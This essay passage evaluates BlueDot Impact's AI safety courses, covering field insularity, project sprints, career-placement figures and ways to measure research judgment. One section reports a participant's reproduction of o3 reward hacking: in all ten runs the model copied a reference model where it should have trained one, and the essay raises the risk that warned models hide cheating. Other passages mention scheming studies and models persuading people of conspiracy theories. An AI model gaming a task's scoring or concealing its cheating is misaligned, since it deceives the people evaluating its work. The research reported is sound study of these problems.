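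The agreement that Jones noticed in these votes doesn't show whether people copied one another. They may have agreed from the start because similar people apply to the course and they had all just read the same articles. If an article is misleading, five people who read it alone can all make the same mistake, and a secret ballot won't prevent that. When people are more often wrong than right, the majority of their independent votes is also less reliable than one person's vote. If each of five people is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Beginners may well be wrong more often than right on some questions about agendas. The best reason to collect their opinions separately is therefore to bring out disagreements worth discussing, rather than to find a majority view to trust.

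### A small world

The experts whose opinions participants read may not have formed them independently either. In December 2025, Celia Ford argued in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, that AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from outside scrutiny. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the field, including training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Funders and researchers cluster in a few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes. Many publish on their own forums because peer review takes months. Ford thinks groupthink can pass for truth under these conditions. Ford also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the best known of these donors.

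Interpretability is one of Ford's examples. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a lighter explanation in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." None of this shows interpretability is a bad bet, but a newcomer who sees hundreds of people working on it may assume each of them judged it independently, when some went where the supervisors and money were. Nanda once suggested a vote among five respected researchers, which has the same problem if the five learned their views from each other.

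Ford also cites researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. They compare these studies with ape language research 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They want more careful claims because they take the danger seriously. A survey course could assign their paper with one of the studies it criticises, so that participants see how people who share the same fears can disagree about evidence.

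Replies to Ford on Transformer's site were divided. One commenter, who runs an AI safety programme, largely agreed, and said the field has a start-up mentality and spends too little time checking its assumptions. Another thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date. This person wrote that before ChatGPT, programmes recruited mainly among effective altruists and rationalists (a related community interested in clear reasoning), because most of the interested people were there, but that most programmes now look elsewhere, and BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn. The same commenter pointed to the range of organisations and approaches in the field, and doubted that universities would look better in a fair comparison. A third mentioned that UK AISI had courted traditional academics, and that most people in MATS publish at mainstream conferences.

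These are good answers to the charge that the field is closed, but they are a weaker defence of what happens inside a course, because people who arrive through LinkedIn still read the same list as everyone else. Newcomers from elsewhere do bring objections that insiders have stopped noticing, if they feel able to raise them. When the data scientist applied, she asked for a cohort with at least one person who had industry experience. She didn't get one, and few of the hundreds of people on the course's chat seemed to have that background. Wider recruitment since then should have made such a request easier to meet. Organisers could also try to place at least two people from outside the field's usual circles in each cohort, since people find it easier to admit a doubt after someone else has.

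### Changing one's mind

How far a course moves participants' opinions, in either direction, is a poor sign of their judgment. Clifford became much more motivated to work on AI during the course, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of the news at the time. The participant who had wanted arguments on both sides barely moved, which may have been the right response. If organisers would have assigned persuasive articles for an agenda whether or not it was promising, their persuasiveness is little evidence of whether it is.

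People can also become sceptical for bad reasons. The data scientist took AI risk less seriously after reading *Superintelligence*, partly because of a strange passage about copying the values of AI systems built by aliens in other universes. The passage made it hard for her to take the more sensible parts of the book seriously, though the main argument doesn't depend on it.

She judged other claims very well. Her university's popular online course said that a superintelligent system would surely understand that nobody wants the whole Earth turned into paper clips. She had once been inclined to let this sort of claim pass, but she could now explain that a system can understand what people want without having any reason to do it. She also objected to a passage in the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum that described an AI system as learning to deceive the people evaluating it. She thought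 the people had simply misjudged some images. Ngo agreed that the wording was ambiguous and rewrote the passage to say that deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of the time. She had caught one mistake that made AI sound safer than the argument allowed and another that made it sound more sinister, though she still couldn't say how worried she was.

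## Whether a short project supplies the missing practice

A project at the end of a survey course could supply some of the practice that the readings and discussions lack. Participants have to choose a question, decide how to investigate it, and explain the result. How much practice they get depends on how many of the decisions they make themselves.

### From ten hours to a separate sprint

In 2021 the project was optional and took about ten hours over four weeks. Participants who returned the feedback form rated it 6.6 out of ten, lower than the readings (7.5) or the discussions (7.8), although most of the low scores came from people who hadn't finished their project. Many wanted more time or support. One wanted a 15-minute chat about whether their project idea was a sensible size.

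BlueDot Impact later admitted that it had run the project phase of its early 2023 course poorly, and that those projects were more about career planning than research. In March 2024 the project phase had four weekly meetings, which BlueDot Impact devoted to testing an idea quickly, developing it further, and publishing it. Participants in the June 2024 course had about 20 hours for their projects. Jones reports these results:

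| Course | Participants who submitted a project | Submissions that judges rated high-quality | Participants who produced a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17% | no figure | no figure |
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The 17% is a poor baseline because the 2023 projects were a different kind of work. The two 2024 courses are easier to compare. If the share of high-quality submissions had stayed at 42% in June, 21% of participants would have produced a high-quality project. A little under half of the rise from 15% to 28% therefore came from more people submitting something, and the rest from better ratings.

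By 2026 the project had become a separate course. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours on a project and meet for an hour each week with about eight peers and an AI safety expert. At the end they publish a blog post and a thread on X. The expert helps them choose and refine a manageable project, but doesn't teach them to code. This is roughly the help the participant in 2021 asked for. However, graduates of the main technical course now have to apply separately for the sprint, and those who don't apply finish the course with only a one-page plan.

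### What changed between March and June 2024

In March, BlueDot Impact moved participants into new groups when the projects began, so that people working on similar topics could help one another. According to Jones, attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion meeting to 54% at the first project meeting and 39% at the final one. Several facilitators blamed the reshuffle for breaking up groups that had got to know each other.

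In June, participants stayed in their cohorts, set goals at regular check-ins, and had to give one another feedback. They received templates for the project proposal and the write-up. They could also look at the best projects from March, which answered the question BlueDot Impact's staff heard most often about projects.

Jones thinks these changes probably improved attendance in the project phase but isn't sure which ones did. The figures suggest that something about the project phase got better, since fewer people reached the last discussion meeting in June (67%) yet more submitted a project. But every cohort got all the changes at once, so nobody can tell whether the template mattered more than keeping people together.

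Other changes may also have raised the ratings. BlueDot Impact used new advertisements, which may have attracted more persistent people. It also recruited project judges through a public job advert for the first time, instead of relying on its staff, contacts and facilitators, and the new judges may have been more generous. Participants who had seen winning projects and the judges' criteria knew what the judges liked, which could raise their ratings without making them better at choosing what to study. Jones thought the participants' writing had improved only slightly, so presentation probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

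BlueDot Impact could have checked the judges by giving them a mixture of March and June projects with the dates removed. It could have tested the template by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the cohorts. Even if the template clearly led to better projects, it might not help people choose their next project without it.

### One project, decision by decision

A project from a one-week sprint in December 2025 illustrates who makes the decisions. A software engineer set out to reproduce a finding about reward hacking by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored. METR had reported that OpenAI's o3 model did this very often on one task, in which o3 had to make a training script run faster while producing almost exactly the same trained model. It could cheat by copying a finished reference model instead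 of training one.

In a write-up published by BlueDot Impact, the engineer describes running o3 on the task ten times and having another model, GPT-5, judge whether each attempt was genuine. GPT-5 classed all ten as cheating. Adding a sentence telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model didn't help. A different sentence, warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, reduced the cheating to three runs in ten.

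| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of project to offer | BlueDot Impact suggested improving research tools or repeating and extending published research. |
| Which kind to do | The engineer leaned towards tools, and the mentor pushed for research. |
| Whether the problem is important | METR had already decided to investigate it. |
| Which task to use | The engineer chose one on which METR had found a lot of cheating. |
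| How to detect cheating | The engineer chose one of METR's methods and left out the others for lack of time. |
| What to add to the original work | The engineer tried the two extra sentences. |
| What the result means | The engineer called the effect "brittle" and listed the weaknesses of the experiment. |

The engineer made most of the later decisions, and did so quite well. The two extra sentences took little effort to test, and the failure of the first suggests that o3 hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions. Ten runs per version were enough to show that the warning had some effect, since a gap as large as ten against three would otherwise turn up only about three times in 1,000. But ten runs were too few to show how large the effect is, because the true rate of cheating with the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

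A model that expects disqualification also has a reason to hide its cheating. If GPT-5 judged only what o3 submitted, it could have missed cheating in some of the seven apparently honest runs. The engineer looked through some of the logs and saw o3 trying real ways to speed up the training, which is reassuring. The write-up ends with a long, unranked list of possible next steps, including more tasks, more models, other warnings, and an automatic check that the training had actually run. The automatic check should come first, because without it nobody knows whether other warnings reduce cheating or only hide it. Choosing among these steps would have been good practice in research judgment, and a mentor could have asked for it in the last meeting.

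### Repeating a study or posing a question

In a guide for software engineers, BlueDot Impact recommends reproducing one interesting finding with a small tweak and not worrying much about novelty, because good research taste takes months to develop. This is sensible advice for someone with 20 to 40 hours, and people seem to follow it. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact published summaries of eight projects from its January sprint. Six repeated or extended existing work, and the other two built tools.

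People who repeat a study have to decide what they can leave out, and whether an unexpected result comes from their own mistake or from the original. They can also practice interpreting results. Alexis Wang's January project examined a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. The test gives a model a moral dispute from an online forum, then a version rewritten from the other person's side. A sycophantic model agrees with the narrator both times. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. On the posts that kept those details, the measured rate of sycophancy was 13 percentage points lower, though still substantial. A participant who has found a problem like this is likely to ask how other teams produced their test data.

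Repeating a study gives less practice in asking whether anyone needs the answer, because the original researchers already chose the question. The guide suggests following one's curiosity and, for a 20-hour project, picking a paper whose code is available. These suggestions help people finish on time but don't help them much in finding an important question. One reader noted that people might spend much of their time reading several papers to find one that was neither too hard nor too easy to reproduce. A mentor could save them that time by giving them a suitable paper, but they would then get little practice in choosing one.

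Participants sometimes have to reconsider their plans. Begmuratov wanted to repeat a study of poems used to attack AI models, but found that the paper didn't give enough detail and switched projects after talking to the mentor. Begmuratov then tested four models on 100 conspiracy theories and found that they tried to persuade people in 85 to 100% of cases, confirming an earlier study by FAR.AI. Deciding to abandon a project is a large part of research, and participants don't practice it when they only read about finished studies.

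None of the eight January projects was about scalable oversight or agent foundations. BlueDot Impact had selected them as good work, so they may not represent what all participants chose. But a 25-hour project favours subjects in which an experiment can finish in an afternoon. Participants could practise choosing between agendas by writing a one-paragraph proposal for each of two and explaining to the mentor why they picked one.

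### Time, expertise and money

Participants in June 2024 had three complaints, the first of which was about time. Some participants and a facilitator thought 20 hours was too short for a substantial project, and that several of the suggested ideas would take a beginner longer than that. Facilitators had said much the same in March, when some projects overran.

Participants also found that others in their group worked on different topics and couldn't give expert feedback. This was partly a result of keeping cohorts together. The sprint addresses this by bringing in an expert, though one person can't know every subject either.

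Finally, people got stuck on programming and wanted more help with it. One of the 14 engineers in the December sprint wanted to turn the method from a paper on debate into a standard test that other researchers could run. In an account published by BlueDot Impact, the engineer describes losing an hour or two to a problem with security certificates and much more time to sparsely documented software. After meeting the mentors, the engineer cut the project down to two models arguing and a weaker model judging, and it ran by the end of the week. This was useful work, but most of the decisions were about software, which left little time to consider what the test showed about debate.

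Running the debate paper's code from start to finish cost about $35. BlueDot Impact offers Rapid Grants for such costs, and by April 2026 it had made 77, worth more than $50,000 in total. Most paid for computing or access to models. The six larger grants that BlueDot Impact described totalled $26,000 and paid for things like meetups and travel, so the other 71 probably averaged around $340. By late November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* listed 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million. The grants now cover living costs too, with a maximum of $20,000 each.

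The March 2026 grant rules for sprint participants give applicants a little practice in judgment. Applicants explain how their project relates to AI safety, which experiments they will run first, and what those will cost. They can usually expect $50 to $100 for a first attempt and up to $500 once they have promising results. They therefore have to decide whether an early result deserves more work and then convince the grantmaker.

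### Letting AI write the code

BlueDot Impact now has another answer to the shortage of time and engineering help. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, Sam Dower advises participants to let AI write all of their code, arguing that 30 hours isn't enough to learn both programming and research. Dower shares Nanda's view of how research taste develops.

An AI agent could save participants a lot of programming time. Suppose a participant has 25 hours and spends eight on the write-up, since BlueDot Impact recommends at least a full day. If programming takes 12 of the remaining 17 hours, five are left for choosing experiments and thinking about results. If an agent cuts the programming to three hours, 14 are left.

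Dower accepts that participants need to know the code does what they intended, and suggests they ask the same model to summarise it, then question the model until they are confident. But a model that misunderstood the experiment when it wrote the code may repeat the misunderstanding in the summary. A better check is to try the code on cases with known answers. In the reward-hacking project, the engineer could have given GPT-5 a few runs known to be honest and a few known to involve cheating, some of it well hidden, and counted GPT-5's mistakes.

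Participants will probably learn less programming this way. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people work alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, which the study links to help that replaces people's own reasoning. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding. Dower could fairly reply that the sprint isn't meant to teach programming, provided participants understand enough to notice when the code no longer tests their original question. For example, someone who didn't know whether GPT-5 was given the whole run or only the final submission couldn't judge how much evidence seven honest runs provide.

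Togelius's concern that finished work reveals less about a beginner than it used to also applies to short projects. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and points out that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them gains the skill. Yao's evidence suggests that tests without AI help can show which one did. Research projects have no such test yet, and nobody would want researchers to stop using AI.

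### What agents do without a researcher

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what a project looks like when nobody supplies the judgment. The team took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

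The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

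The agents also received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults the human experts later found. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave the most serious criticisms similar weight to the many minor ones that came with them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked judgment, creativity or something else. But a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, and work from October 2026 describes similar weaknesses. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose cheap experiments based on a recent paper and found that they were less good at judging their own proposals. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*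 (2026), an agent repeatedly developed its own question into a finished paper, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

This supports Dower's advice up to a point. The agents could write code and come up with first ideas, but they were bad at deciding when a test was too weak, when to start again and which criticism to take seriously. Participants who delegate the programming but make those decisions themselves get more practice at them than participants who spend 12 hours debugging. If they delegate the decisions too, they may still end up with working code, many experiments and a careful list of limitations. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, people who had spent months on the same question could see what was wrong with the agents' work. A judge reading beginners' projects may miss such problems, so a rise in the share of high-quality submissions would now be weaker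 evidence of better judgment than in 2024.

The sprint's weekly meetings are a better place to find out. Before each meeting, participants could ask an AI reviewer to criticise their project. They would then pick the two most serious criticisms and say whether they would fix the experiment, start again or carry on. The mentor would pick two from the same list before hearing their answer. This would take about ten minutes and give participants practice at something the agents did badly, with feedback the same day. The feedback would only be as good as the mentor's judgment.

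## What is known about what participants go on to do

Course organisers usually count how many participants later work on AI safety. This is easier to measure than whether participants' decisions are getting better, which a mentor can see by meeting them every week. Nearly all the published figures come from the organisers themselves, and only one of their assessments deals directly with research judgment.

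### Feedback forms from 2021

In the summer of 2021, around 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which is good for a free online course. About half of the participants (83) returned the feedback form, and they reported being 10% more likely, on average, to pursue a career in AI safety.

The form asked participants for their current likelihood and their likelihood before the course at the same time. The organisers reasonably preferred this to using the application forms, because applicants have a reason to sound keen. But people who have just spent two months on something they enjoyed may also remember being less committed beforehand than they were. The people who didn't reply probably included most of those who had lost interest. If the non-respondents' plans hadn't changed, the average increase for everyone would be about 5%. It is also unclear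 whether the 10% increase is in percentage points, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 50% or from 40% to 44%.

Some of the comments are more informative than the average. One participant would otherwise have spent another year or two reading papers occasionally without knowing which to prioritise. Another would have read most of the material months or years later. A third had wondered about a career in AI safety for five years and was now much surer that it wasn't the right path. That could well have been a good decision, but it would count as a failure if the course were judged by how many participants went on to careers in the field.

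### From 18 people to 123

The best career data are for the 2022 course, for which BlueDot Impact received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Application forms and CVs suggested that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024, BlueDot Impact surveyed the alumni and checked their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts. It counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full time, which is 36% of 342, though BlueDot Impact published the figure as 37%.

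One strength of this count is that the 342 includes everyone who received an offer. Many training programmes leave out the people they can't find. Generation, a job-training charity, explains in *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* that it used to drop graduates from the calculation once it lost touch with them, and describes this as standard practice. If 45 of 100 graduates have jobs and a programme can reach only 60 people, including all 45, this method gives a placement rate of 75% instead of 45%. BlueDot Impact avoided this mistake, and may have missed a few people who work on AI safety without mentioning it online. But it was looking for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and it didn't report how many alumni answered the survey.

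BlueDot Impact divided the 105 additional people into two groups. When they applied, 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot Impact compared those plans with what they did later, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course, though the end of its post counts all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans. BlueDot Impact says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them.

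The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20, or £12,500 each if "most of the 20" means 12. Any of these would be cheap for a new full-time worker, provided the course was the reason they got the job. The figures leave out participants' own time and the cost of any later fellowship that also helped.

In 2022, assessing applications took two people two weeks, and running the course took another person three months. BlueDot Impact later reduced these costs by automating most of the work, but it also began to pay for advertising. Jones reports that in 2024 each accepted application from LinkedIn adverts cost about £228, more than half of what the whole course had cost per student in 2022.

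The 105 people shouldn't count equally towards the course's impact, because someone who would never otherwise have entered the field could contribute a whole career. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field three months early, it added about 21 years of work in total, and if it brought them in a year early, it added 85. BlueDot Impact doesn't estimate how much time they saved. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* similarly argues that placing people sooner and reaching people who would never have found the field are both worth funding but need different evidence, and that a placement rate doesn't distinguish between them.

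### Who would have gone into the field anyway

People who apply to spend several hours a week on AI alignment are already unusually likely to end up working on it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* quotes Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with Erwan, saying in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Without knowing what the 85 people with plans would have done had they not taken the course, we can't tell whether its effect on them was large or close to nothing.

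The 20 are better evidence, because BlueDot Impact had a record of their plans from before the course. But a student who signs up for a long course on alignment is probably already interested in it, even without a career plan, and might well have entered the field anyway through a friend or a summer programme. Former participants may also give the course too much credit out of gratitude when an organiser asks what it did for them.

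In the two years between the application forms and the follow-up, OpenAI released ChatGPT (in November 2022) and jobs in AI safety multiplied. On a fairly narrow count, the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Many of the 342 would have found it easier to get a job in 2024 whether or not they had taken a course.

If the field had about 700 people in January 2024, the 123 from this one course made up more than a sixth of it. That is possible, since few other introductions existed in 2022, but BlueDot Impact may also count more generously. Its *Startup studio* puts the field at about 2,000 people and says it needs to reach 100,000 by 2030. BlueDot Impact taught the course, wants the field to grow fifty-fold and raises money for that purpose, so it has an incentive to count doubtful cases as successes, even if its staff try to be fair. An outsider could check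 this by classifying a sample of the profiles without knowing how BlueDot Impact had classified them.

### The 108 applicants without a place

Bernardi's "never" is too pessimistic. BlueDot Impact could look up the 108 people who applied in 2022 and didn't receive an offer, in the same way as the people it accepted, but it has not reported doing so.

The comparison should leave out the 18 people who were already in the field. Of the remaining 324 participants, 105 (32%) later worked on AI safety. These 324 were exactly three times as many as the rejected applicants, so for each rejected applicant who entered the field anyway, three participants would probably have done so without the course. The table gives three hypothetical results.

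| Rejected applicants later working on AI safety | Participants who would have done so anyway | Participants the course added | Cost of each added participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 108 | 33 | 72 | £2,100 |
| 22 of 108 | 66 | 39 | £3,900 |
| 32 of 108 | 96 | 9 | £16,700 |

BlueDot Impact could still correctly report in all three cases that 123 of its alumni work on AI safety. Because the group of rejected applicants is small, the answer would be rough. In the middle case, the gap between the two groups is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points.

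BlueDot Impact chose whom to accept. If it picked the most capable and committed applicants, they would have done better even without the course, and the comparison would overstate the course's effect. But this selection may not have made much difference. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared participants whose applications had the top rating, "strong yes", with everyone else on the course. Of those with the top rating, 14% produced a high-quality project, against 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one meeting, against 30%. However, facilitators singled out 11% of the top group as especially promising, compared with 5% of the rest.

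That analysis covered only admitted applicants, so the ratings might matter more if it included the weakest applicants. But it suggests that people just above and just below the admission cutoff are fairly similar. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and found that some were now seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already succeeded. That is too few people to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that the number in the table's first column is close to zero.

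A better comparison would therefore use only borderline applicants. In March 2024 BlueDot Impact accepted some of the applicants it had rated "neutral", and they made up a quarter of the course. It could have chosen them by lottery, so that they differed only by chance from the "neutral" applicants it rejected. It was going to reject some anyway, because the number of facilitators usually limited the number of places.

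The courses are now large enough that admitting borderline applicants at random could give a useful estimate of their effect. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact said it rejected more than half of the applicants to its general strategy course and about 75% of those to its governance course. Suppose it gathers 1,000 borderline applicants over several months and admits half of them by lot. If 30% of those admitted and 20% of the others are working on AI safety two years later, the difference is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about five. Whoever classifies the applicants' profiles shouldn't know who got in, and should ignore any survey sent only to alumni, because it would reveal extra jobs only among those admitted.

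Some rejected applicants would read the curriculum anyway, since it is free online, so the comparison would measure what the cohort, the facilitator and the introductions add to the readings. That is probably more useful for BlueDot Impact to know, because the readings cost almost nothing to share.

Even a lottery for course places would not show whether a course adds workers to the field. If a participant gets an organisation's only opening instead of an equally good applicant who was turned away from the course, the participant's career has changed, but the field has no more workers than it would have had otherwise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* suggests that junior researchers may be what the field is least short of. If so, this displacement could be common, and a course would do more good by improving the people who get the jobs than by adding more applicants.

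### BlueDot Impact's later totals

BlueDot Impact doesn't seem to have published another follow-up as detailed as the one for 2022. It has published totals, but the wording varies.

| When | People trained | What they went on to do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 2023 | over 2,000 | testimonials only |
| 2025 | about 5,000 | around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" |
| Undated profile on a job board | over 7,000 | "hundreds" at Anthropic, DeepMind and UK AISI |
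| Home page, November 2026 | over 10,000 | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| Technical course page, late 2026 | over 10,000 | "100s" working on making AI go well |

Even the number of people trained is uncertain. In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact said that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, but its yearly figures elsewhere for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1,300. In December 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* page listed 10,000 alumni in one paragraph and 12,000 people trained in another, perhaps only because nobody had fully updated it.

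The job figures differ more. In 2025, BlueDot Impact reported around 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs. About a year later, with twice as many alumni, it reported hundreds working on making AI go well. The first figure probably includes jobs in biosecurity and general policy that the second leaves out, since the number of graduates in high-impact jobs is unlikely to have fallen. On its job board, BlueDot Impact makes a narrower but much more ambitious claim, that hundreds of graduates work at just three organisations.

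BlueDot Impact claims on its home page that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't explain there how it got the figure. If that rate applied to all 10,000 alumni, 2,500 of them would have found such roles. Erwan said in a podcast BlueDot Impact released in October 2026 that something like two to three thousand people in the world were working full time on making AI go well. So the 25% probably describes only recent graduates, or uses a broad definition of an impactful role, or both.

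The placement rate also depends on who counts as a graduate. If 200 people start a course, 120 finish it and 30 find such roles, the rate is 25% of those who finished but only 15% of those who started. Jones reports that 17% of participants dropped out of the March 2024 course. Among the rest, professionals came to 7.6 meetings on average, undergraduates to 5.9 and high school students to 4.5. BlueDot Impact therefore continued to favour professionals, who are also closer to being employable, so a later rise in its placement rate could come partly from teaching fewer undergraduates.

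BlueDot Impact's current admissions policy has a similar effect. In April 2026 the organization said it wanted people who were "already taking action", for instance by applying for roles, and told applicants to ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" This is a reasonable way to choose participants when places are scarce, but it means BlueDot Impact selects people partly on whether they will do what it later measures. If admissions became stricter, the 25% figure would probably rise even if the teaching stayed the same.

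### What employers and funders report

There doesn't seem to be an independent evaluation of what BlueDot Impact's courses achieve. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers do research in teams, did have an external assessment. It raised the same difficulty with the programme's main figure, which is that participants were already interested in AI safety when they joined.

Employers seem to think well of survey courses. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AGI. When asked how job-seekers could best build their skills, several leaders named the same few programmes. BlueDot Impact's courses came top of the list, ahead of MATS and several other fellowships. This is encouraging, since these leaders read job applications and have less reason than a course organiser to exaggerate. But BlueDot Impact has taught thousands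 of people, far more than the fellowships, so more leaders will have heard of it. Its courses are also free and easy to recommend to almost anyone. Todd and his colleague didn't ask the leaders whether people who had taken a survey course judged research better than people who hadn't.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys that the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), ran in 2020 and 2023. Each time, it asked a few hundred people who were working on large-scale risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. In one section, respondents listed their four most important influences without prompting. This is better than asking alumni whether a particular course helped, because someone who barely remembers the course won't mention it.

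But the survey has the opposite weakness from a placement rate, because it leaves out everyone who took a course and did something else. Thirty of 200 respondents naming a course would be impressive if 100 people had taken it, but much less so if 10,000 had. Coefficient Giving concluded that this kind of work has had large effects on people's careers. That may be right, but the funder was also evaluating its own grants. It funds BlueDot Impact, which said in a 2025 job advert that it had received $35 million from Coefficient Giving.

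*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers plans rather than outcomes. It reports that the vast majority of people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Many presumably already intended to when they signed up.

### From "poor" to "okay"

Getting a job in AI safety is only weak evidence of research judgment. An employer may hire someone to write software or run events, and even a researcher may spend years carrying out other people's ideas. The only direct assessment of participants' judgment is still Jones's verdict on the June 2024 course, that most people's research taste went from "poor" to "okay".

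Jones defined research taste as the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. This is narrower than research judgment because it leaves out the ability to read a result correctly. Jones and colleagues interviewed many participants, spoke to several facilitators, and looked at what some people did just after the course, but they judged research taste mainly from the projects. They did not define "poor" and "okay" on a scale, and nobody rated participants' taste when they arrived.

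Participants write their projects at the end of the course, so a project can show that someone's taste is now okay but not that it used to be poor. This makes Jones's claim about participants' taste at the start more doubtful than the claim about their taste at the end. Jones must have inferred the earlier poor taste from something else, perhaps applications or experience with earlier groups. Jones had even less evidence about the half of participants who never submitted a project.

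There are also reasons to take the assessment seriously. Jones had seen many beginners' projects, was writing mainly to improve the next course, and had nothing to gain from calling its results mediocre. In the review, Jones rates the course's effect on motivation and skills as "okay, but not excellent" and admits that the team had not been deliberate enough about which skills it was teaching.

Jones also says the team considered admitting only people who already had good critical thinking, writing skills and research taste, and then teaching them about the field. They found that relatively few applicants would qualify. Such a course might have had an excellent placement rate, but its graduates would have had good research taste before they enrolled.

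## How research judgment could be measured

To find out what a course adds to participants' research judgment, someone has to measure that judgment before and after. In the review of the June 2024 course, Jones wrote that the team's real aim, more people doing useful work on important problems, was slow and very difficult to measure. The team therefore counted it as progress if participants rated the readings higher, came to more meetings, seemed to understand more, and submitted more and better projects.

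Most of these measures can improve while judgment stays the same. High course ratings are weak evidence of better judgment, as the Harvard physics classes suggest, and getting a job in the field may have little to do with either the course or the person's judgment.

Measuring participants' agreement with the course, for example through a quiz on which agenda is most promising, doesn't separate those who weighed the arguments from those who picked up the cohort's opinions. This is perhaps the most tempting measure, because organisers think their own views are sensible.

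A test of judgment needs questions whose answers participants can't have read, and a scoring standard other than the organisers' opinions. Four existing ideas partly meet these requirements.

### Forecasting unpublished results

Researchers often have results they haven't published yet. An organiser could describe these researchers' experiments to participants and ask how likely each one was to work. For example, participants could estimate the probability that a probe trained on one model's lies will catch at least 80% of another model's. Participants can't look up the answer, and their estimates can be checked against the results rather than someone's opinion.

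The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If an experiment fails, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36.

People do best under this rule by forecasting what they believe. If someone believes the chance of success is p but forecasts q, their expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is smallest when q equals p. For example, someone who believes the chance is 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24 if they forecast 0.6, and 0.28 if they exaggerate to 0.8.

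A participant can also improve their score without getting better at telling experiments apart. If 30% of the experiments succeed, forecasting 30% every time gives an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A course that taught people only that most experiments fail would produce this gain. That lesson is useful, but to see whether participants learned more than that, organisers should compare each participant's score with the score from forecasting 30% every time.

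Experts might not do well on such a test. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a study in which 208 academics forecast how much effort online workers would put into a key-pressing task under 15 incentives. The average of the academics' forecasts was very accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But more senior or more cited academics were no more accurate than the others. As a group, academics beat non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the incentives.

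DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, looked at 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. People who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. This consistency matters for testing a course, because a score that changed at random from one set of experiments to the next would not measure a skill.

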